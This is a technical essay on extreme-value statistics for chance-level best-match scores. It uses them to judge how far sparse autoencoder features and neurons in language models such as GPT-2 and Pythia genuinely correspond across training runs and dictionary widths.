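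In any realistic comparison of activations, the number of independent inputs $n$ is much larger than $\ln M$. When comparing directions, however, $n$ is the dimension of the space, which can be small. Suppose 32,768 candidates point in random directions in a 30-dimensional space. Then $\beta$ is 0.35 and the formula gives a largest absolute cosine of 0.71, close to the exact expected value of 0.69. The law for small $\ln M$ gives 0.78, so it is the wrong approximation for units that share a low-dimensional subspace.

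### Fixed dimension

When the dimension $d$ stays fixed and only the number of directions grows, the best match approaches 1. Cai and colleagues derived the law for the smallest angle $\Theta$ among all pairs of $m$ random points on the unit sphere:

$$P\bigl(m^{2/(d-1)}\,\Theta\le x\bigr)\to 1-e^{-Kx^{d-1}},\qquad K=\frac{1}{4\sqrt\pi}\,\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma((d+1)/2)}$$

To adapt the law to a single target, note that a small cap of angle $x$ around the target covers a share $2Kx^{d-1}$ of the sphere. The expected number of $M$ candidates inside it is $2KMx^{d-1}$, so for the smallest angle $\theta$ to the target

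$$P\bigl(M^{1/(d-1)}\,\theta\le x\bigr)\to 1-e^{-2Kx^{d-1}}$$

The best-match score is $\cos\theta$, or about $1-\theta^2/2$ when the angle $\theta$ to the best match is small. Its gap to 1 shrinks like $M^{-2/(d-1)}$, and the rescaled score has a Weibull-type limit with $\alpha=(d-1)/2$. In three dimensions, the cosine between random directions is uniform between −1 and 1, so the expected best of $M$ is exactly $1-2/(M+1)$. With 1,000 unrelated candidates, the expected best score is about 0.998.

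In higher dimensions, the maximum approaches 1 very slowly. The law predicts that in 30 dimensions, a thousandfold increase in the number of candidates divides the gap to 1 by only about 1.6, but it is accurate only once the smallest angle is small. Cai and colleagues simulated 50 random points 200 times and found that the limit described the smallest angle well in two dimensions but poorly in 30, where the angle was far from zero. For the 32,768 candidates in 30 dimensions, the law predicts a largest absolute cosine of 0.74 instead of 0.69. The fixed-dimension law is therefore mainly useful in a few dimensions.

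### How slowly the normal maximum converges

Even when all the conditions hold, the Gumbel limit for normal variables is inaccurate at any practical $M$. Fisher and Tippett noted the "extreme slowness" of the convergence. In *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, Hall (1979) showed that even with the best choice of constants, the largest difference between the true distribution function and the Gumbel one is proportional to $1/\ln M$, so halving the error requires squaring the number of candidates. In *Asymptotic Distribution and Moments of Normal Extremes*, Nair (1981) derived convergence rates for the moments.

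For the explicit constants $b_M$ and $a_M$ above, Lei and colleagues found the leading term of the error, which is slightly worse:

$$\frac{(\ln\ln M)^2}{16\,e\,\ln M}$$

It comes from the factor $e^{-\delta^2/2}$ omitted from the derivation. Since $\delta$ is roughly $\ln\ln M/(2\sqrt{2\ln M})$, $\delta^2/2$ is roughly $(\ln\ln M)^2/(16\ln M)$. The remaining factor of $1/e$ is the peak height of the Gumbel density.

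This expression is accurate only for astronomically large $M$. It gives 0.012 at both $M=1{,}000$ and $M=32{,}768$, and it rises with $M$ until about $M=1{,}600$. It is several times smaller than the actual errors because it keeps $\ln\ln M$ but drops $\ln 4\pi$, which is larger at these values of $M$.

| Maximum of $M$ standard normal variables | $M=1{,}000$ | $M=32{,}768$ |
|---|---|---|
| Crude bound $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ | 3.717 | 4.560 |
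| Mean, Gumbel approximation | 3.272 | 4.152 |
| Mean, exact | 3.241 | 4.134 |
| 95th percentile, Gumbel approximation | 3.916 | 4.677 |
| 95th percentile, exact | 3.884 | 4.662 |
| Largest gap between the distribution functions | 0.048 | 0.038 |

Dividing the means and percentiles by $\sqrt{n-1}$ converts them to signed correlations. The Gumbel approximation is too high in every row, but by less than 1%, so it is slightly conservative as a threshold. The crude bound, which authors sometimes quote as the size of the maximum, is 15% too high at 1,000 candidates and 10% too high at 32,768.

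Lei and colleagues' expansion of the normal tail leads to a much better formula for the mean. Averaging its first correction over the Gumbel distribution gives

$$E[\max]\approx b_M+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\left(\gamma-\frac{(c-1-\gamma)^2+1+\pi^2/6}{4\ln M}\right),\qquad c=\tfrac12\ln(4\pi\ln M)$$

This yields 3.242 and 4.135 for the two values of $M$, within 0.001 of the exact means.

Other choices of constants can reduce the error without changing its rate of convergence. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, centre the maximum at $b=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/M)$, the level that one variable in $M$ exceeds on average, and use the scale $b/(1+b^2)$. They proved that the largest error is then below $1/\ln M$ for $M\ge 5$, a third of Hall's bound of $3/\ln M$. The errors they computed are far smaller than either bound. At $M=1{,}000$ the largest error is about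 0.015, compared with 0.053 for the constants in Hall's theorem. With Hall's constants, it takes $10^{60}$ variables to reduce the error to 0.0024.

The constants of Gasull and colleagues have a smaller maximum error over all $x$ than the classical constants, but they give a less accurate 5% significance threshold at $M=1{,}000$. They put the 95th percentile at 3.960, while the classical constants give 3.916, which is closer to the exact value of 3.884.

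### When to compute $F^M$ directly

*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) divides the Gumbel approximation for the maximum of normal variables into steps and bounds the error of each. The counting step, which replaces $F(t)^M$ with $e^{-M(1-F(t))}$, adds an error of order $\ln M/M$. For 1,000 candidates, the difference is at most 0.0003. Approximating the normal tail by $e^{-x}$ adds an error of order $(\ln\ln M)^2/\ln M$, which accounts for almost all of the inaccuracy. Exponential variables avoid this second error because their tail already has that shape. Their maximum converges at the rate $1/M$, according to results cited in *Convergence rate of extremes for the general error distribution*.

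The slow step is unnecessary when $F$ is known. For a chance correlation on $n$ inputs with normal activations, the tail probability is

$$q(t)=P(|r|>t)=I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{n-2}{2},\tfrac12\right)$$

where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard numerical libraries provide. For cosines between directions in $d$ dimensions, the first argument is $(d-1)/2$. The exact distribution of the largest absolute value is then $(1-q(t))^M$, and half of $q(t)$ takes its place for signed scores. It is safest to compute this as $\exp(M\ln(1-q))$, with a routine for $\ln(1-q)$ that stays accurate when $q$ is tiny. In single precision, $1-10^{-8}$ rounds to 1 and the whole tail disappears.

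Direct computation matters most with few inputs or few dimensions, where the normal approximation to $F$ adds further error. With 100 images and 1,000 candidates, the Gumbel formula gives an expected signed maximum of 0.329 instead of 0.319. With a million independent inputs, the Gumbel error is about 0.00003, too small to affect any comparison of features, so the limit works well for quick estimates. The limit also gives a two-parameter curve to fit to simulated maxima when the form of $F$ is unknown.

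## How the chance maximum grows with candidate count and dictionary width

For a quick estimate of the chance level, a researcher can keep the leading term of the Gumbel centring constant and drop the rest:

$$\text{chance maximum}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{\nu}}$$

$M$ is the total number of units searched across all layers. For decoder directions, $\nu$ is the dimension of the layer. For correlations, it is the number of independent inputs, minus one for centring. The chance maximum depends on $M$ only through $\log M$, so $M$ matters much less than $\nu$.

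This rough rule is too high, by about 10% at 32,768 candidates. Restoring the remaining terms of the constant and the mean of the Gumbel distribution gives a corrected version for signed scores:

$$E[\max]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt\nu}\left(\sqrt{2\ln M}-\frac{\ln\ln M+\ln 4\pi-2\gamma}{2\sqrt{2\ln M}}\right)$$

For absolute scores, $2M$ replaces $M$. The rough rule works better as a threshold than as an estimate of the maximum, because in 768 dimensions the best of 32,768 random directions exceeds it only about 7% of the time.

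### A form that stays below 1

Both formulas assume that $\nu$ is much larger than $\ln M$. With 32,768 candidates in 20 dimensions, the rough rule gives a cosine of 1.02, which is impossible. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived a form that works for any $\nu$ of 2 or more:

$$\sqrt{1-M^{-2/(\nu-1)}}$$

This is the earlier limit $\sqrt{1-e^{-2\beta}}$ with $\beta=\ln M/(\nu-1)$. Geometrically, a candidate has a cosine of at least $t$ with the target only if the target lies in a cap around that candidate. The formula gives roughly the $t$ at which the total area of the $M$ caps equals that of the sphere. When $\nu$ is much larger than $\ln M$, the formula reduces to the rough rule.

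Zhang uses absolute values. In the earlier example of 32,768 candidates in 30 dimensions, the spherical form gives 0.72, slightly above the exact mean of 0.69. Zhang's limiting distribution supplies the missing correction. Replacing its random term by the Gumbel mean gives

$$\max|r|\approx\sqrt{1-c\,M^{-2/(\nu-1)}\left(1-\frac{2\gamma}{\nu-1}\right)}$$

$$c=\left[\frac{\nu-1}{2}\,B\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\nu-1}{2}\right)\sqrt{1-M^{-2/(\nu-1)}}\right]^{2/(\nu-1)}$$

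where $B$ is the beta function. This yields 0.69 in 30 dimensions and 0.154 in 768, in agreement with the exact values.

### Random decoder directions in 768 dimensions

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 768-dimensional layers. The table gives the chance maximum in 768 dimensions for one target and a dictionary of random directions.

| Dictionary width | Rough rule | Spherical form | Corrected version (signed) | Exact mean, signed | Exact mean, absolute |
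|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.147 | 0.146 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.137 |
| 16,384 | 0.159 | 0.158 | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.148 |
| 32,768 | 0.165 | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
| 131,072 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.179 |

These levels are low, but researchers who assume the chance level is zero will still misread their results. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares features from fine-tuned language models with Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the base model. The mean maximum cosine was about 0.071 in 3,584 dimensions. The paper interprets this as "weak but non-zero alignment", on the grounds that random unit vectors have an expected cosine of about zero.

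A single random pair has an expected cosine of zero. If the base dictionary has 16,384 features, as the fine-tuned ones do, the highest cosine among that many random directions has a mean and median of 0.066. The medians in the paper range from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so the typical feature shows no alignment beyond chance. The mean in the paper is slightly higher, probably because a few features have much better matches, with between 0.2% and 0.6% of features reaching a cosine of 0.3.

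### Doubling the candidates and halving the dimension

Doubling $M$ doubles the expected number of candidates above any given level. To bring that number back down, the level has to rise until a single candidate is half as likely to exceed it. On the standard normal scale, a small step $\Delta$ near the maximum divides the tail probability by about $e^{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln M}}$, so the required step is $\ln 2/\sqrt{2\ln M}$. As a cosine or correlation, the increase is

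$$\frac{\ln 2}{\sqrt{2\nu\ln M}}$$

In 768 dimensions, doubling the dictionary width from 32,768 raises the chance maximum by 0.0055, or less than 4%. Five doublings, from 4,096 to 131,072, raise it only from 0.130 to 0.159.

Halving $\nu$ raises the chance maximum by about 41%. In 384 dimensions, 32,768 random candidates give an expected maximum of 0.21. A search in 768 dimensions would need more than 200 million candidates to reach the same level.

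| Dimension | 4,096 candidates | 32,768 candidates | 131,072 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 768 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4,096 | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.069 |

An error in the candidate count therefore has little effect on the estimate, but an error in $\nu$ can make it useless. Counting only a tenth of the candidates would lower the estimate by about 15% at these widths.

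The same arithmetic applies to the earlier comparisons between searches of different sizes. Bricken and colleagues found a median score of 0.46 for neurons and 0.72 for dictionary features, whose search was eight times larger. Even if the 0.46 were entirely due to chance, the larger search would raise it to at most about 0.55 at the same $\nu$. Search size alone therefore cannot explain the gap if $\nu$ is the same for neurons and sparse features, which it may not be. Wang and colleagues searched twice as many candidates in Mamba as in Pythia, which raises the chance level by about 3%, for example from 0.30 to 0.31.

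### Why match rates fall in wider dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders of several widths on one layer of Pythia-160M, using different random seeds but the same data in the same order. Both the mean maximum cosine between two dictionaries and the fraction of shared features fell as the dictionaries grew. If chance dominated the scores, the mean maximum cosine would instead rise slowly with width.

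The growth of the chance maximum can hide part of a decline in agreement, but it cannot explain one. It hides up to about 0.006 per doubling in 768 dimensions, and less if many features have real counterparts. The true decline is therefore probably slightly steeper than the decline in the mean maximum cosine.

The shared fraction is even less sensitive to chance. Paulo and Belrose match features one to one, separately for encoder and decoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both matchings choose the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. A single random direction in 768 dimensions reaches 0.7 with a probability below $10^{-100}$, so no feasible number of random candidates would be likely to produce a match. For the best of 32,768 random candidates to reach about 0.7, both dictionaries would have to lie in a common space of about 30 dimensions.

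By this criterion, 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M at a dictionary width of 32,768, compared with 30% in the wider Llama 3 8B dictionaries. These two results differ in model as well as width, so the sweep within Pythia is better evidence that the shared fraction declines as width grows.

One-to-one matching makes little difference at this threshold. Paulo and Belrose report that the shared fraction is essentially the same when they use maximum cosines instead. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares the sets of features that the two methods match on GPT-2 dictionaries and finds that their overlap is 97.8% of their union.

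The decline is more likely to occur because wider dictionaries contain more rare features, which training determines less precisely. In the 32,768-feature dictionaries, the features that fired most often tended to recur in all eight other runs, while the rarest tended to recur in none. Longer training also raised the agreement between seeds.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data while holding the dictionary width and number of training steps fixed, and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the fraction of features shared at a threshold of 0.7 was 2.2% with 5 million tokens, 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. The match rate rose more than tenfold even though the number of candidates and the dimension, and therefore the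 chance level for random directions, stayed the same.

The absolute level of those match rates is less certain. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples, the two features have the same index in their respective dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the two runs had started from independent weights. Shared initial weights would raise the cosines for reasons unrelated to the model's features.

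### Features that persist in every larger dictionary

The results in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* seem at first to contradict this account. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on two text-embedding models. They call a direction persistent if one-to-one matching pairs it with a direction in every larger dictionary at a signed cosine of at least 0.7. At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of directions were persistent in the Gemini model and 69.4% in the Nemotron model. With activation correlations in place of cosines, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

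A larger dictionary offers each target more candidates, so the chance maximum does rise with width, but far too little to matter here. In the 3,072 dimensions of Gemini's embeddings, the chance maximum for random directions rises from 0.069 with 8,192 candidates to 0.080 with 131,072. A direction from a 4,096-feature dictionary also has to pass the test at each of the five larger widths.

The conflict with Paulo and Belrose comes mostly from the choice of denominator. Paulo and Belrose ask what share of a wide dictionary recurs in another equally wide one, while Peng and colleagues ask what share of a narrow dictionary survives in wider ones. Their own comparison of seeds, for the Gemini model, shows how both results can hold:

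| Width | Matches between two seeds | Share of the dictionary | Persistent in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

The widest of these dictionaries has 64 times as many features as the narrowest, but only 38 times as many matches between seeds. Wider dictionaries therefore have more matches in total, but a smaller share of their features match. Persistence is harder to compare across rows, because a dictionary of 512 features has to match eight larger ones and a dictionary of 32,768 only two. The widest dictionary in the table has the lowest persistence despite this easier test.

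The number of active features per text also varied with width, from 32 in the narrower dictionaries to 128 in the widest. When Peng and colleagues retrained the 4,096-feature dictionaries with 128 active features, persistence fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. The figure of about 70% therefore depends partly on training settings, but more than half of the directions persisted either way.

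A match that random directions cannot explain may still pair two different features. A larger dictionary also contains more learned features that resemble the target, which can raise the match rate without any random coincidence. For example, one direction in the 2,048-feature Gemini dictionary responds to words beginning with "ab". Peng and colleagues describe it as 0.85 times the widest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times that dictionary's direction for words beginning with "a". Its cosine with the widest dictionary's "ab" direction is then about 0.85, so the two count as a match even though the first is a mixture.

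Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text to test whether similar training data alone would produce matches. Between 26% and 59% of the dictionary directions matched, compared with at most 15%, and a median of 1%, for principal components of the same data. This is useful evidence that the matches are not simply an effect of the data's covariance. But principal components are orthogonal, whereas dictionary directions can cluster where the activations do, so this baseline may underestimate how often unrelated learned features match.

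### Why random directions give a lower bound

The formulas so far assume that directions are spread evenly over the sphere, but learned directions are not, which normally raises the chance maximum. A theorem by Zhang shows that if the target's direction is uniformly random and independent of the candidates, the best absolute cosine is unlikely to exceed the spherical form by much, however the candidates are arranged. Clustering the candidates makes their caps overlap, so they cover less of the sphere. The chance level can rise well above the formula only if the targets and candidates are concentrated around the same directions.

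Two dictionaries trained on the same activations are likely to meet this condition. Suppose targets and candidates are independent draws from one distribution of unit vectors $u$, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of the average of $uu^\top$. These sum to 1, and the mean squared cosine between a target and a candidate is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i^2\ \ge\ \frac1d$$

with equality only when all the eigenvalues are equal. If the directions use only half the dimensions, evenly, the mean squared cosine doubles, which has the same effect as halving $\nu$. (The effective dimension applies the same idea to the activations.)

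Learned dictionaries show this concentration. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* studies 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features, trained on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2. It uses effective rank to measure how many dimensions a set of features occupies. The effective rank was 59–65% of the full dimension for features that almost never recurred in other runs, and 80–81% for the most stable features. The unstable features occupied largely the same subspace in each run, although the individual features differed. If all 16,384 candidates were random directions in a space with as many dimensions as the unstable features' effective rank, the chance maximum would be 0.18 to 0.19, compared with 0.143 in the full space.

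Clusters of related features raise the chance level further. Peng and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.144 between pairs of features for two-letter prefixes in the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 features. That is almost twice the 0.075 that the best of 32,768 random directions would reach with a given target. In the dictionary of 131,072 features, the median was only 0.008. The chance level for learned features may therefore fall with width in some groups, even though it always rises for random directions.

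In the Pythia dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose, features that had different partners in the encoder and decoder matchings had an average cosine of 0.33 with those partners, more than twice the random-direction level of 0.148. Some of these features may have partial counterparts, so 0.33 is not an estimate of chance. But the examples suggest that two features can have a substantial cosine without sharing a meaning. In one pair with a cosine of 0.44, one feature responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks, although Paulo and Belrose chose examples in which the second feature's description fitted poorly.

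The lower bound can fail when two dictionaries concentrate along different directions, as might happen if they came from different layers. Between dictionaries for the same layer, a score at or below the random-direction level gives no evidence of a counterpart. A score moderately above it, such as 0.3 in 768 dimensions, rules out evenly spread random directions but could still be typical of two unrelated features learned from the same activations.

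## Chance correlation from finite tokens and from shared low-dimensional activations

For activation correlations, the value of $\nu$ in the formulas for the chance maximum depends on what we assume it means for two networks to have unrelated units. The two common assumptions can give chance maxima that differ by a factor of several hundred on a large text sample.

The sampling null assumes that the two units' activations are unrelated, so their correlation over unlimited inputs would be zero. Any correlation in the data then comes from the finite number of inputs. The sample correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ independent inputs, so the chance maximum falls toward zero as $n$ grows.

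The random-direction null assumes that both networks represent the same information about each input, but their units point in unrelated directions within the shared activation space. Suppose each network represents only two properties of a token, which vary independently and with equal variance. A unit in one network responds to the first property, and a unit in the other responds to the sum of both. Their correlation is 0.71, and using more tokens makes the estimate more precise without lowering the correlation itself.

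Two networks with independent random starting weights still learn from similar data and respond to the same test inputs, so the random-direction null is usually the more realistic one. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* cites earlier work in which separately trained networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces with different basis vectors, which is close to this null's assumption.

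### The spread of correlations between random directions

Let $x$ be the centred activation vector of the shared space, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A unit with direction $u$ has the activation $u^\top x$ on each input. Over many inputs, its correlation with a unit of direction $v$ is

$$r=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u\;\,v^\top\Sigma v}}$$

The correlation between two units' activations can differ greatly from the cosine between their directions $u$ and $v$. If $x$ has two uncorrelated components with variances 9 and 1, the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles, but their activations have a correlation of $(9-1)/(9+1)=0.8$ because both units mostly follow the component with the larger variance.

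To find the typical size of $r$, we choose axes along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, so that the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the components. We draw every entry of $u$ and $v$ independently from a standard normal distribution, which makes both directions uniformly random. Their lengths cancel in the formula.

The numerator is then $\sum_i\lambda_i u_i v_i$. The products $u_iv_i$ are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the numerator has mean 0 and variance $\sum_i\lambda_i^2=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$.

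In the denominator, $u^\top\Sigma u=\sum_i\lambda_i u_i^2$ has mean $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ and variance $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$. When many components contribute, this variance is small relative to the squared mean, so $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is a good approximation for both factors. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2}=\frac1D,\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

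The effective dimension $D$, also known as the participation ratio, replaces $\nu$ in the formulas for the chance maximum. It equals the full dimension when all the eigenvalues are equal, and is smaller otherwise. Eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a sum of 8 and a sum of squares of 20, so $D$ is 64/20, or 3.2. In a 768-dimensional layer whose $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/i$, $D$ is only about 32. $D$ can be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Sigma$.

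The variance $1/D$ is exact when the eigenvalues are equal and somewhat too high when they are very unequal. A candidate that points strongly along a high-variance component also has a large variance, which increases the denominator of the correlation and limits its size.

### What more tokens can and cannot remove

With a finite number of tokens, the measured covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ contains noise, which makes the activations look lower-dimensional than they are. For roughly normal activations on $n$ independent inputs, $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^2)$ exceeds $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ by about $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2/n$ on average. Dividing by $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2$ combines both sources of chance correlation in one formula:

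$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\approx\frac1D+\frac1n$$

The table compares the two nulls for 98,304 candidates, the number of neurons in GPT2-medium, and an effective dimension of 200 spread evenly.

| Independent inputs | Chance maximum, sampling null | Chance maximum, random-direction null |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.0044 | 0.30 |
| 100 million | 0.0004 | 0.30 |

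Once $n$ is much larger than $D$, adding tokens barely changes the random-direction level. Shuffling one network's tokens to obtain a baseline destroys the shared response to the inputs, so it tests only the sampling null.

### Each target has its own chance maximum

The variance of $1/D$ is an average over random targets. For a particular target, $u$ is fixed and only $v$ is random. The numerator $u^\top\Sigma v$ then has variance $u^\top\Sigma^2u$, and the same approximation for $v^\top\Sigma v$ gives

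$$\sigma_u^2\approx\frac{u^\top\Sigma^2u}{u^\top\Sigma u\;\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},\qquad w_i=\frac{\lambda_iu_i^2}{\sum_j\lambda_ju_j^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of the target's variance that comes from component $i$, and $\lambda_i/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is that component's share of the layer's variance. If the target lies along a single eigenvector, $\sigma_u^2$ is that component's share of the layer's variance. A target along the leading eigenvector has the highest chance level, because almost every candidate contains some of the same component.

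If one component of a layer has 5% of the variance and 950 others have 0.1% each, the layer's effective dimension is 290. With 98,304 random candidates, the chance maximum varies widely between targets.

| Target | Standard deviation of a chance correlation | Chance maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Along the leading component | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Along one of the other components | 0.032 | 0.14 |
| Common baseline from $D=290$ | 0.059 | 0.25 |

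A common baseline of 0.25 would make a chance match for the first target look like a strong counterpart. For the second target it would be too strict, since a score of 0.2 is already well above chance. (The first target's maximum is 0.71 and not 4.4 standard deviations, or 0.98, because candidates that point strongly along the leading component also have unusually large variances.)

Two real networks do not share coordinate axes, and they may share only part of their information. The baseline for a target can still come from quantities that the researcher already has. Suppose the candidates are random mixtures of the neurons in one layer of the second network, where neuron $j$ has variance $s_j^2$ and correlation $r_j$ with the target. The same argument gives

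$$\sigma_u^2\approx\frac{\sum_j s_j^2\,r_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

This is the average squared correlation between the target and the layer's neurons, weighted by their variances. It applies even when the two layers contain different information. If the second layer carries no information about the target, the correlations $r_j$ reflect only sampling noise and the formula gives $1/n$, as under the sampling null. If it carries a lot, the chance level is high, and a best-match score must exceed that level to show that individual units correspond.

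### Neurons with a nonlinearity

The derivation treats each unit as a linear function of the activations, but a neuron applies a nonlinear function to such a linear sum, called its pre-activation. The nonlinear function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. GPT-2 uses a smoothed version of the ReLU.

When two pre-activations are jointly normal, applying a function separately to each cannot increase the absolute value of their correlation and usually reduces it. If two pre-activations have a correlation of 0.3 and each neuron applies a ReLU that is active on half the inputs, the outputs have a correlation of 0.24. If each neuron is active only when its pre-activation is more than one standard deviation above its mean, about 16% of the time, the correlation is 0.15. A baseline from the covariance of the pre-activations is therefore conservative for such neurons.

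Most neurons in GPT-2 may be close to this case. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that neurons without a strong match usually have pre-activations with a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, as in a normal distribution. These statistics describe each neuron separately, so they do not prove that pairs are jointly normal. Neurons with strong matches usually have negative pre-activations and occasional large positive ones. For these neurons, the linear formula can give too low a value, because two units that are extreme on the same few tokens can correlate strongly even if they respond differently to all other tokens.

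In GPT2-medium, the 4,096 pre-activations of a layer are linear functions of a 1,024-dimensional input, so they vary in at most 1,024 dimensions. After the nonlinearity, the outputs can vary in more. A researcher who compares outputs with mixtures of outputs therefore needs the covariance of the outputs rather than the pre-activations.

### The rotated baseline in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* measured correlations between the neurons of five GPT2-medium models on 100 million tokens. If the tokens were independent, the expected best correlation among the 98,304 candidates under the sampling null would be about 0.0004. Neighbouring tokens share a context, so they are not independent, but even if each context of 512 tokens counted as only one input, the chance maximum would be about 0.01. Finite data therefore cannot explain a moderate score for a typical neuron in this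 experiment.

The paper's baseline corresponds to the random-direction null. For each layer of the second model, the researchers multiplied the matrix of neuron activations by a random Gaussian matrix, which approximately rotates it. This replaces the layer's 4,096 neurons with 4,096 random mixtures that carry the same information. They then found each target's highest correlation with any mixture, which gives every target its own baseline. The real search has the same number of candidates, so that number affects both maxima in nearly the same way.

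The stated purpose of the baseline was to check whether the neuron basis matters, or whether individual neurons are just an arbitrary choice of axes. A target that beats its baseline matches a particular neuron better than it matches random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. If a target doesn't beat its baseline, the second network may still represent the information the target responds to, but spread over many neurons.

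The paper plots the baseline distributions but doesn't state an average in the text. Inverting the chance-maximum formula converts a value read from the plot into an effective dimension. For 98,304 candidates, the corrected signed formula gives $D\approx(4.40/b)^2$ for an average baseline $b$. The last column uses the exact distribution for evenly spread directions.

| Average baseline $b$ | Implied effective dimension, formula | Implied effective dimension, exact |
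|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,930 | 1,910 |
| 0.2 | 480 | 470 |
| 0.3 | 215 | 205 |
| 0.4 | 121 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 68 |

Activations spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions would give a baseline of 0.14. A baseline of 0.3 would mean that chance correlations behave as if the layer had about a fifth as many dimensions.

These conversions are rough, partly because they assume that all 24 layers offer equally plausible candidates. The paper found that a neuron's best match tends to lie at a similar depth, so most layers may contribute little to the maximum. If only one layer of 4,096 candidates mattered, a baseline of 0.3 would imply an effective dimension of about 145 instead of 215.

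Second, unequal eigenvalues make the implied dimension too high. In the example layer with an effective dimension of 290, the average chance maximum over random targets is close to 0.2, which corresponds to a dimension of nearly 500 in the table. The implied dimension is that of a layer with equal eigenvalues and the same chance maximum.

The choice of tokens also affects the baseline. The researchers excluded padding, newlines and the beginning-of-text token. They found 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-text token, so including it could have created a high-variance component shared by many units, which would have lowered the effective dimension and raised the baseline.

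Random mixtures are also an imperfect substitute for unrelated neurons. A mixture of thousands of neurons varies smoothly, whereas a real neuron may be active on very few tokens. Two unrelated, rarely active neurons can happen to have extreme activations on the same few tokens. A smooth mixture cannot reproduce this, so the rotated baseline may be too low for the most selective targets.

### How many neurons exceed the baseline

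In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons have an excess correlation above 0.5. This is 1.27% of the total, although the paper gives 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Both of these models have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so the number of candidates cannot explain why GPT2-small has more than three times as many such neurons. The paper notes that GPT2-small also has more neurons with similar weights, but does not establish the cause.

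These 1,253 neurons are unlikely to be chance matches. Many also have clear interpretations, such as responding to a single word, to the position in the text or to a comma in the previous token. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a neuron above the threshold that responds most to tokens for that letter.

No correlation exceeds 1, so a neuron with a baseline above 0.5 cannot have an excess above 0.5, and the count excludes it even if it has a perfect counterpart in every other model. In the example layer, a target along the leading component has a baseline of 0.71, so its excess is at most 0.29. The excluded neurons therefore include those that follow a layer's dominant directions, and these may be among the neurons that the models share most reliably.

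In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of baseline to five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training. They used 5 million tokens, which they described as a relatively small sample. For 36,864 candidates and 5 million independent tokens, the sampling null gives a chance maximum of about 0.002, so the smaller sample matters little except for units that are rarely active.

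| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of neurons above the threshold rose with training, mostly before 200,000 steps, but it depends much more on the threshold than on the training step. Raising every baseline by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.1, which at 300,000 steps cuts the share from 5.71% to 2.41%. Lowering every baseline by 0.1 would double the share. So the figure of about 5% universal neurons is only as accurate as the estimate of the chance level.

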